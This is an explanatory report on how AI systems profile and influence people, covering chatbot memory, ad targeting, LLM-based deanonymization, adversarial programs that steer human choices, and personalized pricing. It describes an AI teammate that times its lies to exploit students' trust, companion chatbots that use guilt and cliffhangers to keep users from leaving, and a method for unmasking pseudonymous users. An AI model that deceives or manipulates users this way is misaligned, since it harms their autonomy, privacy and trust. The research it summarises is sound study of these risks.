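A recommender has to infer from pauses and clicks that Marta likes baking. She might tell an assistant that she bakes at night because the baby keeps her up and kneading calms her. That sentence includes her taste, her circumstances and her reason for baking, while a viewing log would probably reveal only her taste.

ChatGPT has had a memory since April 2024. At first it saved details during a conversation, mostly after strong cues such as an instruction to remember something. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that searches past chats for useful context. OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming* announced a more capable version that keeps revising what it has stored. For example, it updates a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore once the trip is over. OpenAI first released this version to paying users in the United States and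 planned to extend it to free users within weeks. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall in OpenAI's tests rose from 67.9 percent in 2025 to 82.8 percent, and the rate at which ChatGPT followed users' preferences rose from 55.3 percent to 71.3 percent.

ChatGPT can now draw information about a user from past chats, saved memories, standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may be incomplete. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Temporary chats do not add to memory. OpenAI's help page does not state whether memory is on by default, but the technology site BGR reported in 2025 that OpenAI turned saved memories on by default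 everywhere except in the EU.

In practice, ChatGPT has saved most memories without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested copies of their data and donated them. Only 4 percent of the memories followed an explicit request. About 28 percent contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 percent contained psychological information, such as a desire, a belief or a fear of failure. For 35 percent of the users, ChatGPT had saved information about health, although OpenAI's stated policy was not to save sensitive details unless a user asked. Most of the memories, 84 percent, had a direct basis in what the user had written.

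Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found similar results among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT saved more than 95 percent of the memories without an explicit request, and 21 percent of the conversations contained personal health information, which included diet, exercise and sleep as well as illness. More worryingly, ChatGPT sometimes recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis.

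Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they would have counted a memory requested in other words as automatic. They also used language models to classify the memories' contents, and when Dash and colleagues checked this step, the model's labels matched human labels only 74 percent of the time. But the share of automatic memories is so high that such errors are unlikely to change the conclusion. Zaman and Hoque collected their data in February 2026, before OpenAI introduced the version that depends even less on explicit requests.

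Google can start with far more data about a person than a new chatbot account contains. On January 14, 2026, it launched Personal Intelligence, an option that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a person's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data. Google says users can also connect data from Calendar, Drive, Maps and Shopping. The connections are off by default. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), a Google vice president describes asking Gemini about tires for the family minivan. Gemini suggested all-weather tires because Google Photos contained pictures of road trips to Oklahoma, and it found the license plate number in another photo.

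Gemini in effect assembles a small model of the user for each question, whereas X's feed compresses a user's history into numbers before ranking anything. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, explains that Gemini can process about a million tokens, or pieces of text, at once, but a person's emails and photos often exceed this many times over. When a question calls for personal data, Gemini therefore searches the connected apps and places the most relevant pieces in its working context. For a question about restaurants near a hotel, it might retrieve the hotel booking, the flight's arrival time and past dinner reservations. Google says it does not train Gemini directly on people's inboxes or photo libraries, but it does train on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini used in answering.

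Both Google documents describe errors that Gemini can make. It may recommend more concerts because of a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a present for the user's brother. It may suggest an anniversary dinner after a divorce, or plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee. In Woodward's example, a parent who doesn't love golf has hundreds of photos from a golf course because their son does. Every new photo strengthens the wrong conclusion that the parent loves golf. The parent can correct this with one sentence, which is an advantage of assistants over most feeds, although Venkatachary concedes that Gemini sometimes overlooks corrections.

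### Whether chats inform advertising

OpenAI matches ads in ChatGPT to the topic of the conversation, past chats and how the user has responded to earlier ads, according to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). Someone who asks about recipes might get an ad for meal kits. The company began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, on its Free and Go plans, and by August it had expanded the test to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan.

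With ad personalization on, OpenAI may use past chats and memory to choose ads, though a separate switch lets users exclude both. With personalization off, ads depend on the current chat and basic context such as general location. OpenAI's help page does not give the default settings. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI asks users to opt in before personalized ads begin, but does not name the countries where this applies. OpenAI says that advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks, that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and that no ads appear next to conversations about health or politics.

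Whether Google uses personal data for ads depends on the product. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, Google's notice for the Gemini app states that chats "are not being used to show you ads" and that the company will announce any change. In its *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub*, Google promises never to use personal data in Photos for ads unless the user makes the data available to a service that supports ads, such as Personal Intelligence in Search. Sood (2026) reports in *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* that Google revised its privacy policy in October 2026 to make this clear. Gmail, Drive and Photos do not feed targeted ads by default, but connecting them to Search can change that, and some saved data may remain after a user disconnects them. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes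 the same change from the advertisers' side. AI Mode is the conversational version of Google Search.

So a person who connects Gmail to get better answers could also get ads that reflect their mail. The promise about the Gemini app may not last. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reports a Google DeepMind job listing that suggests plans for ads based on Gemini conversations, though a job listing is weak evidence of what a company will release.

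### Traits that people did not state

In 2013, Michal Kosinski and two colleagues published the best-known demonstration that trivial behavior reveals personal traits. They used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers to predict traits including politics and sexual orientation. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85 percent of the time. For gay and straight men the figure was 88 percent, although few of the gay men had liked anything explicitly gay.

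Testing how well a model tells two people apart can make it seem more accurate than it would be in use, especially for rare traits. Suppose one person in twenty has some trait, and a model given one person with it and one without picks the person with it 88 percent of the time. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, a list of the highest-scoring people long enough to include half of those with the trait would be about two-thirds people without it. An advertiser could still profit from the list, since it contains seven times as many people with the trait as a random list of the same length. The consequences for people the model has wrongly classified depend on what the advertiser, or anyone else with the list, does next.

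Language models can make similar guesses from ordinary writing. Someone who complains about the price of a one-bedroom apartment and a faulty Clipper card reader probably lives near San Francisco, where Clipper is the transit card. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier studies in which language models inferred location, occupation and income from online posts with high accuracy. One system, AutoProfiler, uses four cooperating AI agents, and its developers report that 85 to 92 percent of the attributes it extracted were correct. Such figures are hard to judge without knowing how often the most common answer would have been right. The digital twins, for example, scored well by giving typical answers.

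### From a pattern to a name

A collection of facts can single out one person even if none of them is unusual. Lermen and colleagues cite two results. Latanya Sweeney showed that zip code, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87 percent of Americans uniquely. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. If one person in a hundred shared each point with Marta, and the points were independent, only one in a hundred million would share all four. Real points are not independent, since people who live on the same street often use the same station, but few people share both a home and a workplace.

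To put a name to a unique pattern, someone has to match it with a second dataset that includes names. In an early example, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their method needed structured data, so people who only wrote posts under a pseudonym had some protection.

Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models remove that protection. In one experiment, they took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed direct identifiers such as names and links, then gave an AI agent with web search a description of each person. The agent correctly identified 67 percent of them, and 90 percent of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. The researchers also tested the agent on interview transcripts that Anthropic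 had published after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, the agent apparently identified nine and got two wrong, though the researchers could check these matches only by hand.

For larger tests, they built a four-step process. A language model extracts revealing details from a person's posts, such as a job, a city or a hobby. The software turns these into an embedding and searches for similar profiles, much as X's feed searches for posts. Another model compares the best candidates in detail, and a final step estimates how confident the match is, so that the attacker can discard doubtful ones. The researchers used this process to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. They measured *recall*, the share of people correctly found, at a fixed *precision*, the share of matches that are correct.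 At 99 percent precision, recall was 45 percent, compared with 4 percent for the embedding search without the detailed comparison and 0.1 percent for an adaptation of the Netflix method.

Results were much weaker when there was less to compare. In a test that used only users' opinions of films in different Reddit communities, recall was 2.8 percent at 99 percent precision. At 90 percent precision, recall rose from 3 percent for users who mentioned one film in both places to 48 percent for those who mentioned at least ten.

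The researchers also split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and tried to match each earlier set to one of 10,000 later ones. At 99 percent precision, they matched about a third of the users. People's jobs, interests and concerns evidently stay stable enough that a year-old record can identify a person.

These success rates are probably higher than an attacker would achieve against people trying to stay anonymous. The Hacker News users had made their identities public, so they may have been careless about what else they revealed. Two halves of one Reddit account are also likely to resemble each other more than a person's main and secret accounts do. However, newer models would probably do better than the ones tested, such as GPT-5.2.

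In most of the tests, every person also had a match somewhere in the pool. A real attacker may be looking for people who have no account there at all. Lermen and colleagues write precision as

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

where π is the share of people who do have a match. TPR is the share of those people whom the attack matches correctly, and FMR the share whom it matches to the wrong account. FPIR is the share of people without an account to whom the attack assigns one anyway. Take an attack with a TPR of 50 percent and error rates of 1 percent each. If everybody has a match, 98 percent of its answers are right. If only one person in a hundred has a match, 33 percent are.

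An attacker can compensate by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues estimate that this would still find at least 9 percent of the matchable Reddit users at 90 percent precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. The evidence for this is weak, because 90 percent precision would require no more than about one false match per million people without an account, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. But an attacker who is looking for one particular person and can check a few candidates by hand needs much less precision.

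## Can a system that predicts people's choices also change them?

A system that predicts people's choices can also change them in laboratory experiments, at least when the choices are small and the system controls the rewards. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained one neural network to imitate people's choices and a second program to exploit that network, then tested the second program on real people. The first network could estimate how people would respond to new sequences of rewards because it had learned from records of people responding to many different sequences.

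### An opponent trained on an imitation

In the main task, a participant chooses between two squares on a screen a hundred times. After each choice, the participant sees either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. The program decides before each choice which squares would pay. Its goal is to make people prefer one square, the target, which the researchers picked in advance. It has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the session, so it can't simply pay people to choose the target.

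To build the imitation, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a small *recurrent neural network*, a kind that carries a memory from one step to the next, to the choices of 484 people from an earlier experiment. After each choice, the network updates its memory with the choice and its result, then gives a probability for the next choice. The researchers froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train the second program, which they call the adversary, against it, because training on real people would have taken far too long. The adversary received a point whenever the simulated person chose the target. The researchers then tested it on 157 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers chose the target 70 percent of the time, when equal rewards might lead one to expect 50.

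Participants saw only the result of the square they picked, so they missed any reward on the other square. The adversary's main tactic was to place the non-target square's rewards at moments when the person was likely to choose the target. Someone with a 90 percent chance of choosing the target at each of those moments would find, on average, only two or three of the 25 rewards on the other square.

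In simulations, the adversary first put a reward on the target every turn, then did so less often once the simulated person was choosing it consistently, which saved rewards for later. When the person switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated person tended to try the other square once and go back if there was no reward. The adversary left that visit unrewarded and put a reward on the square one turn later, when the person had just left.

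These results depended on having the right model of the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option pays and usually picks the higher one. That adversary got Q-learners to choose the target 73 percent of the time. The researchers then simulated each adversary against the other type of learner. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55 percent of the time, and the one trained on Q-learning got simulated humans to choose it only 58 percent of the time. Using the wrong model of learning therefore eliminated roughly 70 to 80 percent of the effect.

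Even with the right model, the adversary was less successful against real people than against the imitation, where it had reached 76 percent. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. More generally, they note that the network learned from ordinary sessions, while an adversary pushes people into unusual ones, where the network's predictions are least reliable.

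### Mistakes, trust and teamwork

In the next experiment, unlike the one with the squares, the adversary had no access to people's responses. Participants saw 350 shapes, one after another, and had to press the space bar for the common ones, which made up 90 percent, and hold back for the rare ones. The adversary controlled only the order, which it set using how far the session had gone and how many shapes of each type had appeared. When the rare shapes came at random, people made 9.5 errors on average. With the adversary's order, 139 people averaged 11.7.

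The adversary had put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when participants in the training data had made more mistakes. It couldn't put them all there, because a cluster of rare shapes would have kept people alert. Two extra mistakes in 350 is a small effect, and the figures cover only people who made fewer than 32 errors, a cutoff the researchers applied to both groups. Still, the adversary produced the effect using only a pattern common to most people, who get worse at holding back as a dull task goes on.

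The last experiment was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, a human investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part to a partner. The experimenter triples the amount, and the partner returns a share of it. If the investor sends 10 units, the partner receives 30, and returning 10 leaves both with 20. The adversary played the partner, and Dezfouli and colleagues trained two versions of it. One played 209 people and maximized its own earnings. The other played 155 people and tried to make the two players' totals equal. The selfish version earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random, and the fair version left a smaller gap between the players' totals.

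The selfish adversary began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once investors trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. The fair one also began generously, to get cautious investors to send more, since an investor who sends fewer than five units stays ahead whatever the partner does. The same knowledge of how people respond to generosity served both goals, and the researchers set the goal by changing what earned the program points.

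An adversarial AI can also exploit a group's trust. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students each answered 25 rounds of trivia with an AI teammate. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the AI according to whose answers they trusted, and the team scored the points it had given to correct answers. The AI was right 75 percent of the time for the first ten rounds, then began choosing when to lie. When it lied, it gave the same wrong answer as the student who had been most accurate so far.

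To time its lies, the AI used a forecast of the students' trust. In one version, the average trust in a teammate with s right answers and f wrong ones is

trust = (1 + a·s) / (2 + a·s + b·f)

where a and b measure how strongly people react to successes and failures. With both set to 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give a trust of 75 percent, and three more wrong answers reduce it to 60. A neural network that looked at the last five rounds predicted the students' behavior better than this formula. Attacks with either model lowered the teams' scores, but the students also gave the AI's answers fewer points as its failures accumulated. Comparing scores before and after the attack began cannot show how much of the damage came from good timing, since an assistant that simply became less accurate would have done harm too.

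### The Choice Engineering Competition

The task with the two squares comes from a contest that *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced. The contest tested whether mathematical models of choice work better than psychological rules of thumb for influencing people's choices. Researchers could enter a static reward schedule, which was the same for every participant, or a dynamic one, which reacted to each person's choices. About 6 × 10^46 static schedules satisfy the rule of 25 rewards per side, far too many to try, so designers needed some theory of how people learn.

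In simulations before the contest, Dan and Loewenstein had shown how much an accurate model of a learner could help steer its choices. Against a Q-learner, a simple rule of thumb that placed the target's rewards first and the other side's last produced a 55 percent preference for the target. A static schedule optimized for Q-learning produced 64 percent, and a dynamic one 70 percent. Schedules optimized for a different model of learning produced only 53 and 52 percent, less than the rule of thumb.

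The organizers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) reports that the most effective schedule in the organizers' study came from CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, including following recent trends, repeating the last choice and exploring. It beat schedules built on Q-learning and on intuition alone. But RaCaS, a dynamic algorithm that its designers had built on a hunch, scored highest across both tracks. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that RaCaS led 262 participants to choose the target 69.8 percent of the time. The better of its two versions beat the best static schedule by between 3 and 8 percentage points.

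The contest therefore did not settle whether models beat intuition. In *Behind RaCaS*, published on Springer Nature Communities, one of the RaCaS designers recalls that the team's best static schedule, also built on rules of thumb, reached roughly 64 percent and did not differ significantly from the model-based static winner.

The hunch behind RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", came from watching colleagues try out early reward schedules. They kept saying they had worked out the logic, and they seemed to enjoy it. RaCaS gives participants a logic to work out by rewarding them in a simple, slowly changing pattern as long as they keep choosing the target.

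| Trials | When the target pays |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every second choice |
| 12–25 | Every third choice |
| 26–40 | Every fourth choice |
| 41–60 | Every fifth choice |
| 61–80 | Every fourth choice |
| 81–100 | Every third choice |

If the participant tries the other side, the pattern stops and resumes only when they have settled on the target again. RaCaS hides many of the other side's rewards by placing them on the same trials as the target's. Someone who has correctly worked out that the next click on the target will be rewarded is very unlikely to click the other side. RaCaS places the other side's remaining rewards near the end, when most participants have stopped checking that side.

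Participants earned about 25 cents from the rewards, which is what they would have expected from choosing at random. Choosing the target every time also yields exactly 25 rewards, so sticking with it was no worse than choosing randomly. Participants who divided their choices fairly evenly did better, finding 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest. Preferring the target was still understandable, because the other side had usually paid worse when participants tried it, and trying it less gave them less chance to learn otherwise.

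Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that people value regularity for its own sake. The contest is better evidence of the size of the effect than of this explanation, because RaCaS combined an attractive pattern with concealment and a penalty for exploring. The designers acknowledge that they cannot separate a liking for predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk. Dezfouli's adversary also reached 70 percent on the same task, with no built-in assumption that people like patterns.

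The scores also give a rough idea of how much a system gains by responding to the individual. Static schedules, which ignored everything the participant did, raised the average from 50 to about 64 percent. Dynamic schedules, which reacted to the participant's choices, raised it to about 70. This suggests that around 14 of the 20 points came from regularities shared across people, although the two kinds of schedule differed in other ways too. Even the dynamic schedules had no data about a participant beyond a few minutes of clicks.

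### Detecting a schedule from behavior

Participants cannot easily notice such a schedule because each sees only their own rewards. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues propose looking for traces of it in people's behavior. They fit recurrent networks to choices from the two-option task and the reaction task. The networks have only four memory units, few enough to analyze completely. The researchers then calculate each network's *fixed point*, the level of preference at which it would settle if a person kept choosing one option and getting no reward.

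In the two-option task, this point was −0.24 in ordinary sessions and +1.11 under an adversary. If these numbers are log-odds of choosing the option, as their units suggest, they correspond to probabilities of 44 and 75 percent. People would normally lose interest in an option that stops giving rewards, but under the adversary they would go on choosing it. George and colleagues found a similar reversal in the reaction task.

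They also report that a person's fixed point before manipulation predicted their susceptibility to it, with a correlation of −0.60. The 36 percent who resisted had started almost indifferent between the options. The correlation could help an auditor protect people at risk or a manipulator choose targets. But it may overstate how well anyone can predict susceptibility. If susceptibility means the change from a person's starting point, people who start low have further to rise, and errors in measuring the starting point would produce a negative correlation even if everyone were equally susceptible.

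George and colleagues suggest an audit that fits the small network to each user's log and flags anyone whose fixed point drifts outside the natural range. The auditor would need the company's logs and a sample of unmanipulated behavior to establish that range. Ordinary events could also cause drift. A viewer who keeps opening an app after several dull evenings may be responding to a clever schedule or waiting for the new season of a favorite series.

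### How a seller exploits a fixed learning rule

The selfish partner in the trust game was generous first and greedy later. Theory explains why this works against anyone who learns by a fixed rule that the other side knows. Computer scientists often judge a learning rule by its *regret*, which Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines over n rounds as

regret = (1/n) × (total payoff of the best single option − total payoff received)

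A learner's *regret* is the gap between what it earned and what it would have earned by choosing the best single option every time. A *no-regret* rule brings average regret per choice toward zero in the long run, whatever happens. Many common no-regret rules are *mean-based*, meaning that they almost always pick the option with the best results so far. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can exploit this pattern despite the no-regret guarantee.

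Their example can be restated as a café with four regular customers. A coffee is worth 25 cents to two of them, 50 cents to another and $1 to the last. Each can order one coffee a day for 120 days, and the day's price appears only on the bill. At a single fixed price, the café can earn at most $120, whether it charges 25 cents, 50 cents or $1. Instead, it gives coffee away for 60 days and then charges $1. Each customer keeps ordering as long as their total gain from ordering is above zero.

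| Value of a coffee to the customer | Gain over 60 free days | Loss per day afterwards | Last order | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents (two customers) | $15 each | 75 cents | Day 80 | $20 each |
| 50 cents | $30 | 50 cents | Day 120 | $60 |
| $1 | $60 | None | Day 120 | $60 |

The café takes in $160. Three of the customers get no net benefit from their coffee, yet none of them has any regret in the technical sense, because neither ordering every day nor never ordering would have left them better off. With a more elaborate menu of options, the seller can collect almost the full $240 that the coffee is worth to the customers. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this to several buyers who compete for the same item. For the more elaborate scheme, the seller needs to know only how the buyers learn, not what the item is worth to them.

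A real customer would probably stop on day 61. Braverman and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that stopping seems obvious only to someone who knows the scheme, because a buyer who sees a few high bills can't tell whether they are an anomaly or the new norm. They also have mostly advertisers in mind, who often leave bidding to software, and the paper cites evidence that bidding on the search engine Bing is largely consistent with no-regret learning. The paper's most profitable scheme requires buyers to consider bids above what the item is worth to them. If buyers never do that, a seller can still earn more than with a fixed price, but the gain is smaller. In the café example, one such scheme would bring in $140.

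A better learning rule removes the seller's advantage. The 50-cent customer ended with nothing, but would have been $20 ahead by stopping on day 80 like the 25-cent customers. Braverman and colleagues construct a rule that also checks whether the buyer would have done better by acting as if the item were worth less. A seller facing this rule can earn essentially no more than by charging the best fixed price. Hartline describes a related guarantee, no *swap regret*, which means that a learner could not have gained by replacing one option with another every time they chose it. A manipulator facing such a learner does no better than by announcing a policy and sticking to it. This guarantee protects a learner who plays alone, but *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) proves that two learners who both have it can still be manipulated jointly, in a game where the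 manipulator profits when they disagree.

Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, study a learner that is deliberately curious. At time t, it picks the option with the highest value of

average reward so far + c × √(ln t / N)

where N is how often it has tried the option and c sets the strength of its curiosity. The manipulator makes one option pay well for a while, a phase the researchers call the honeypot, and then switches to a trap in which that option is bad for the learner. In one simulation, the option paid 1 for a thousand rounds and then 0.45, while the alternative paid 0.55. The learner stayed with it for about 3,500 more rounds. A learner that watched for sudden drops in reward left after three.

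Whether the deception pays is another matter. It is certain to pay if

(rounds in the trap) × (gain per round) > (rounds of setup) × (cost per round)

with gains and costs measured against the best fixed policy the manipulator could have committed to. In this simulation, the payoffs that Kocabay and colleagues give imply a gain of about 0.09 per round in the trap and a cost of about 0.91 per round in the honeypot. The trap earned about 320 points and the setup cost about 910. The manipulator still finished far ahead of one who had used the fixed policy from the start, apparently because the early generosity kept the learner on the favored option long after the trap had ended. In randomly generated games, deception earned about 2,100 points on average and the fixed policy about 9,900.

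### From a hundred clicks to ordinary life

People in these experiments had no reason to prefer one square over another, which presumably made their choices the easiest kind to influence. The commuters who ignored letters about carpooling had jobs, children and bus timetables to consider. The laboratory results are more relevant to choices between things a person likes about equally, such as two thrillers or two brands of coffee.

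The stakes were also small. Mechanical Turk workers in these experiments received 40 cents for taking part plus a cent per reward, so the RaCaS participants who explored evenly earned only about three cents more than the others. Many people would not think hard for three cents. They might think harder about a mortgage, but they could still choose badly. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which 62 percent of those who talked with a manipulative assistant made harmful financial choices, compared with 36 percent of those who talked with a neutral one.

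The adversary also controlled every reward, and the participant had nowhere else to go. The company behind a video app controls what appears on the screen, but not whether the viewer has a good evening, whether a friend calls or whether a rival has a better film. People outside a laboratory can leave, compare notes with others or read a review. The experiments also don't show how long an effect lasts, since each ended with the session. Field evidence suggests caution about the size of the effects. RaCaS shifted choices by 1.16 standard deviations, while Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of nudges, small changes in how choices are presented, that put the average effect at 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successes.

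In some respects, though, a company has more freedom than the laboratory adversary had. It doesn't have to reward the choices it doesn't want as often as the ones it does. It can change prices and wording as well as rewards, and it has years of data on a person's behavior instead of a hundred clicks. Dezfouli and colleagues needed an imitation because they could not run enough sessions with real people. A service with millions of users could train its software on them directly.

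## Where have deployed systems been shown to exploit routines?

Outsiders rarely get to experiment inside a company's product, so the evidence about deployed systems is less clear-cut than the laboratory evidence. Court records can document what a company knew about a customer and what it sent him, but not what he would have done otherwise. Experiments can measure that difference, but researchers usually have to run them on a copy of the product. The strongest findings so far involve habits that most people share. There is also good evidence that companies keep detailed profiles of individuals, but much less evidence of how much the profiles change what people do.

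### The moment of goodbye

The clearest evidence on timing concerns AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. Their makers earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so most gain when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user tries to leave.

Many users announce that they are leaving, so a company doesn't need to learn when they usually leave. In records from three chatbots, between 11 and 23 percent of conversations contained a phrase such as "goodbye" or "gtg", and the share was more than half among some of the longest conversations.

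The researchers audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations on each app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to the goodbye contained an emotional appeal, with rates ranging from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Some replies said the user was leaving too soon, and others said the companion needed the user or described it grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no such replies. The appeals came after so few messages that the apps could have had very little information about the user. The audit can't establish whether anyone at the companies designed the appeals, since a chatbot could also have learned clingy behavior from fiction in its training data.

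To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues built their own companion on GPT-4. They had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five appeals taken from the audit, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Further seconds, on average |
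|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Every appeal kept people in the conversation longer, but even the most effective one added less than a minute and a half. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they were leaving, and 43 percent replied politely, as they might to a person. Curiosity explained part of the extra time for the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages for all five appeals, but enjoyment did not explain the extra time. The participants had said goodbye because the study told them to, so they may have been in less of a hurry than someone who needs to sleep.

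A second experiment with 1,160 people varied the length of the chat before the goodbye. The hint worked equally well after five minutes and after fifteen. It therefore exploited the common wish to hear the end of an unfinished remark and required no model of the individual person. Another 1,137 people read and rated the replies. The needy and coercive ones raised their stated intention to quit such an app, but the hint, which was the most effective appeal, had no detectable effect on it.

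Companions can also use a person's own schedule. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), interviewed users described companions that ended every turn with another question. As one user left for school, his companion asked to hear all about his day that night, after he had finished studying. The request relied on his daily routine, which he had apparently told the companion about. Interviews can't show whether he would have come back that night anyway.

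### A gambler's betting history

An English lawsuit gives a rare view of how one company modeled a vulnerable customer. The claimant, known in court as RTM, was a problem gambler who used Sky Betting & Gaming's websites. His claim covers about two years ending in early 2019, by which time he had overcome the problem. He argued that the company analyzed his behavior to send him targeted offers, which made him gamble and lose more.

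The company kept around 500 data points on each customer and updated them continuously, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*. Its marketing team used them to build *propensity models*, which estimate how likely a customer is to do something. One model predicted whether a person who bet on sports before matches would also bet during them, so that marketers could encourage the customers most likely to do so. RTM's lawyer argued that the data points included a customer's favorite time of day for gambling, but no judge made a finding on that.

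Sky Betting also recorded how customers reacted to its campaigns. This matters because, as the reminders to students showed, a forecast of who will bet during matches doesn't identify who will respond to encouragement. The High Court, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *High Court*, called this recording of reactions "something of a continuous feedback loop". The models classed RTM as a high-value customer. Separate checks were supposed to stop the company marketing to people at risk, but it had set the financial triggers so high that a man of modest means could not reach them even by spending everything he had. Its witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be among those most at risk of harm.

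In January 2025 the High Court held that the company had acted unlawfully because RTM's addiction had impaired his ability to consent. The Court of Appeal set that decision aside on April 21, 2026, in *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026). The judges held that consent depends on what a person outwardly does, such as ticking a box, and on whether that act, viewed objectively, was free, specific, informed and unambiguous. A company need not prove what was in the customer's mind. The judges also rejected a compromise, supported by the company and the data regulator, under which a customer's addiction would matter if the company knew or should have known about it. They sent the case back to the High Court, which has yet to decide RTM's separate claim that the profiling was unfair.

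The appeal also corrected the account of how Sky Betting used cookies. There was no evidence that the company had used them to personalize the emails and offers RTM complained about. It built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, so a gambler who blocked every cookie would have been about as legible to it.

The court record is strong evidence that a company used regularities in individuals' behavior to decide whom to market to and how, but weak evidence of how much this changed RTM's behavior. The High Court had left compensation for a later stage, and neither court estimated how much he would have bet without the marketing. The first judge accepted that he wanted the offers and perhaps even craved them. He might have bet just as much without the emails, or they might have caused most of his losses.

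### Prices for one shopper

A habit can reveal how much a person is willing to pay. Suppose a bag of coffee costs a shop $5. A regular customer would pay $10 for it, and an occasional one $8. If the shop must set a single price, its best choice is $8, for a profit of $6. If it can recognize the regular customer, it can charge her $10 and the occasional customer $8, for a profit of $8. Her habit then costs her $2. Personalized prices don't always hurt regulars. With three regular customers and one occasional one, the best single price is $10. Personalized prices would then let the occasional customer buy a bag for $8, while the regulars would pay the same as before.

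In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies involved in pricing technology to provide information, and it published its findings in January 2025. According to *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’* (Hong, 2026), the companies could use a shopper's precise location, browser history, purchases and mouse movements to help retailers tailor prices or promotions. They had worked with at least 250 clients, including grocers. The findings describe what the companies' tools can do, but do not establish how often the tools use such data or how many shoppers paid more because of their habits. In August 2026 the FTC proposed warning retailers that using personal data to set prices without disclosing it could break the law.

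The best-known test of actual prices took place on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Consumer Reports (2025) ran a months-long study with the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the media group More Perfect Union, then asked the FTC in December 2025 to investigate the company. *FTC Investigates Instacart's Eversight AI Pricing Tool*, by the law firm McCarter & English, reports that volunteers who shopped for the same item at the same store at the same time saw prices that differed by up to 23 percent, and that the same basket could cost up to 7 percent more. A letter from the Office of Senator Klobuchar (2025) adds that prices differed for nearly three-quarters of the products tested.

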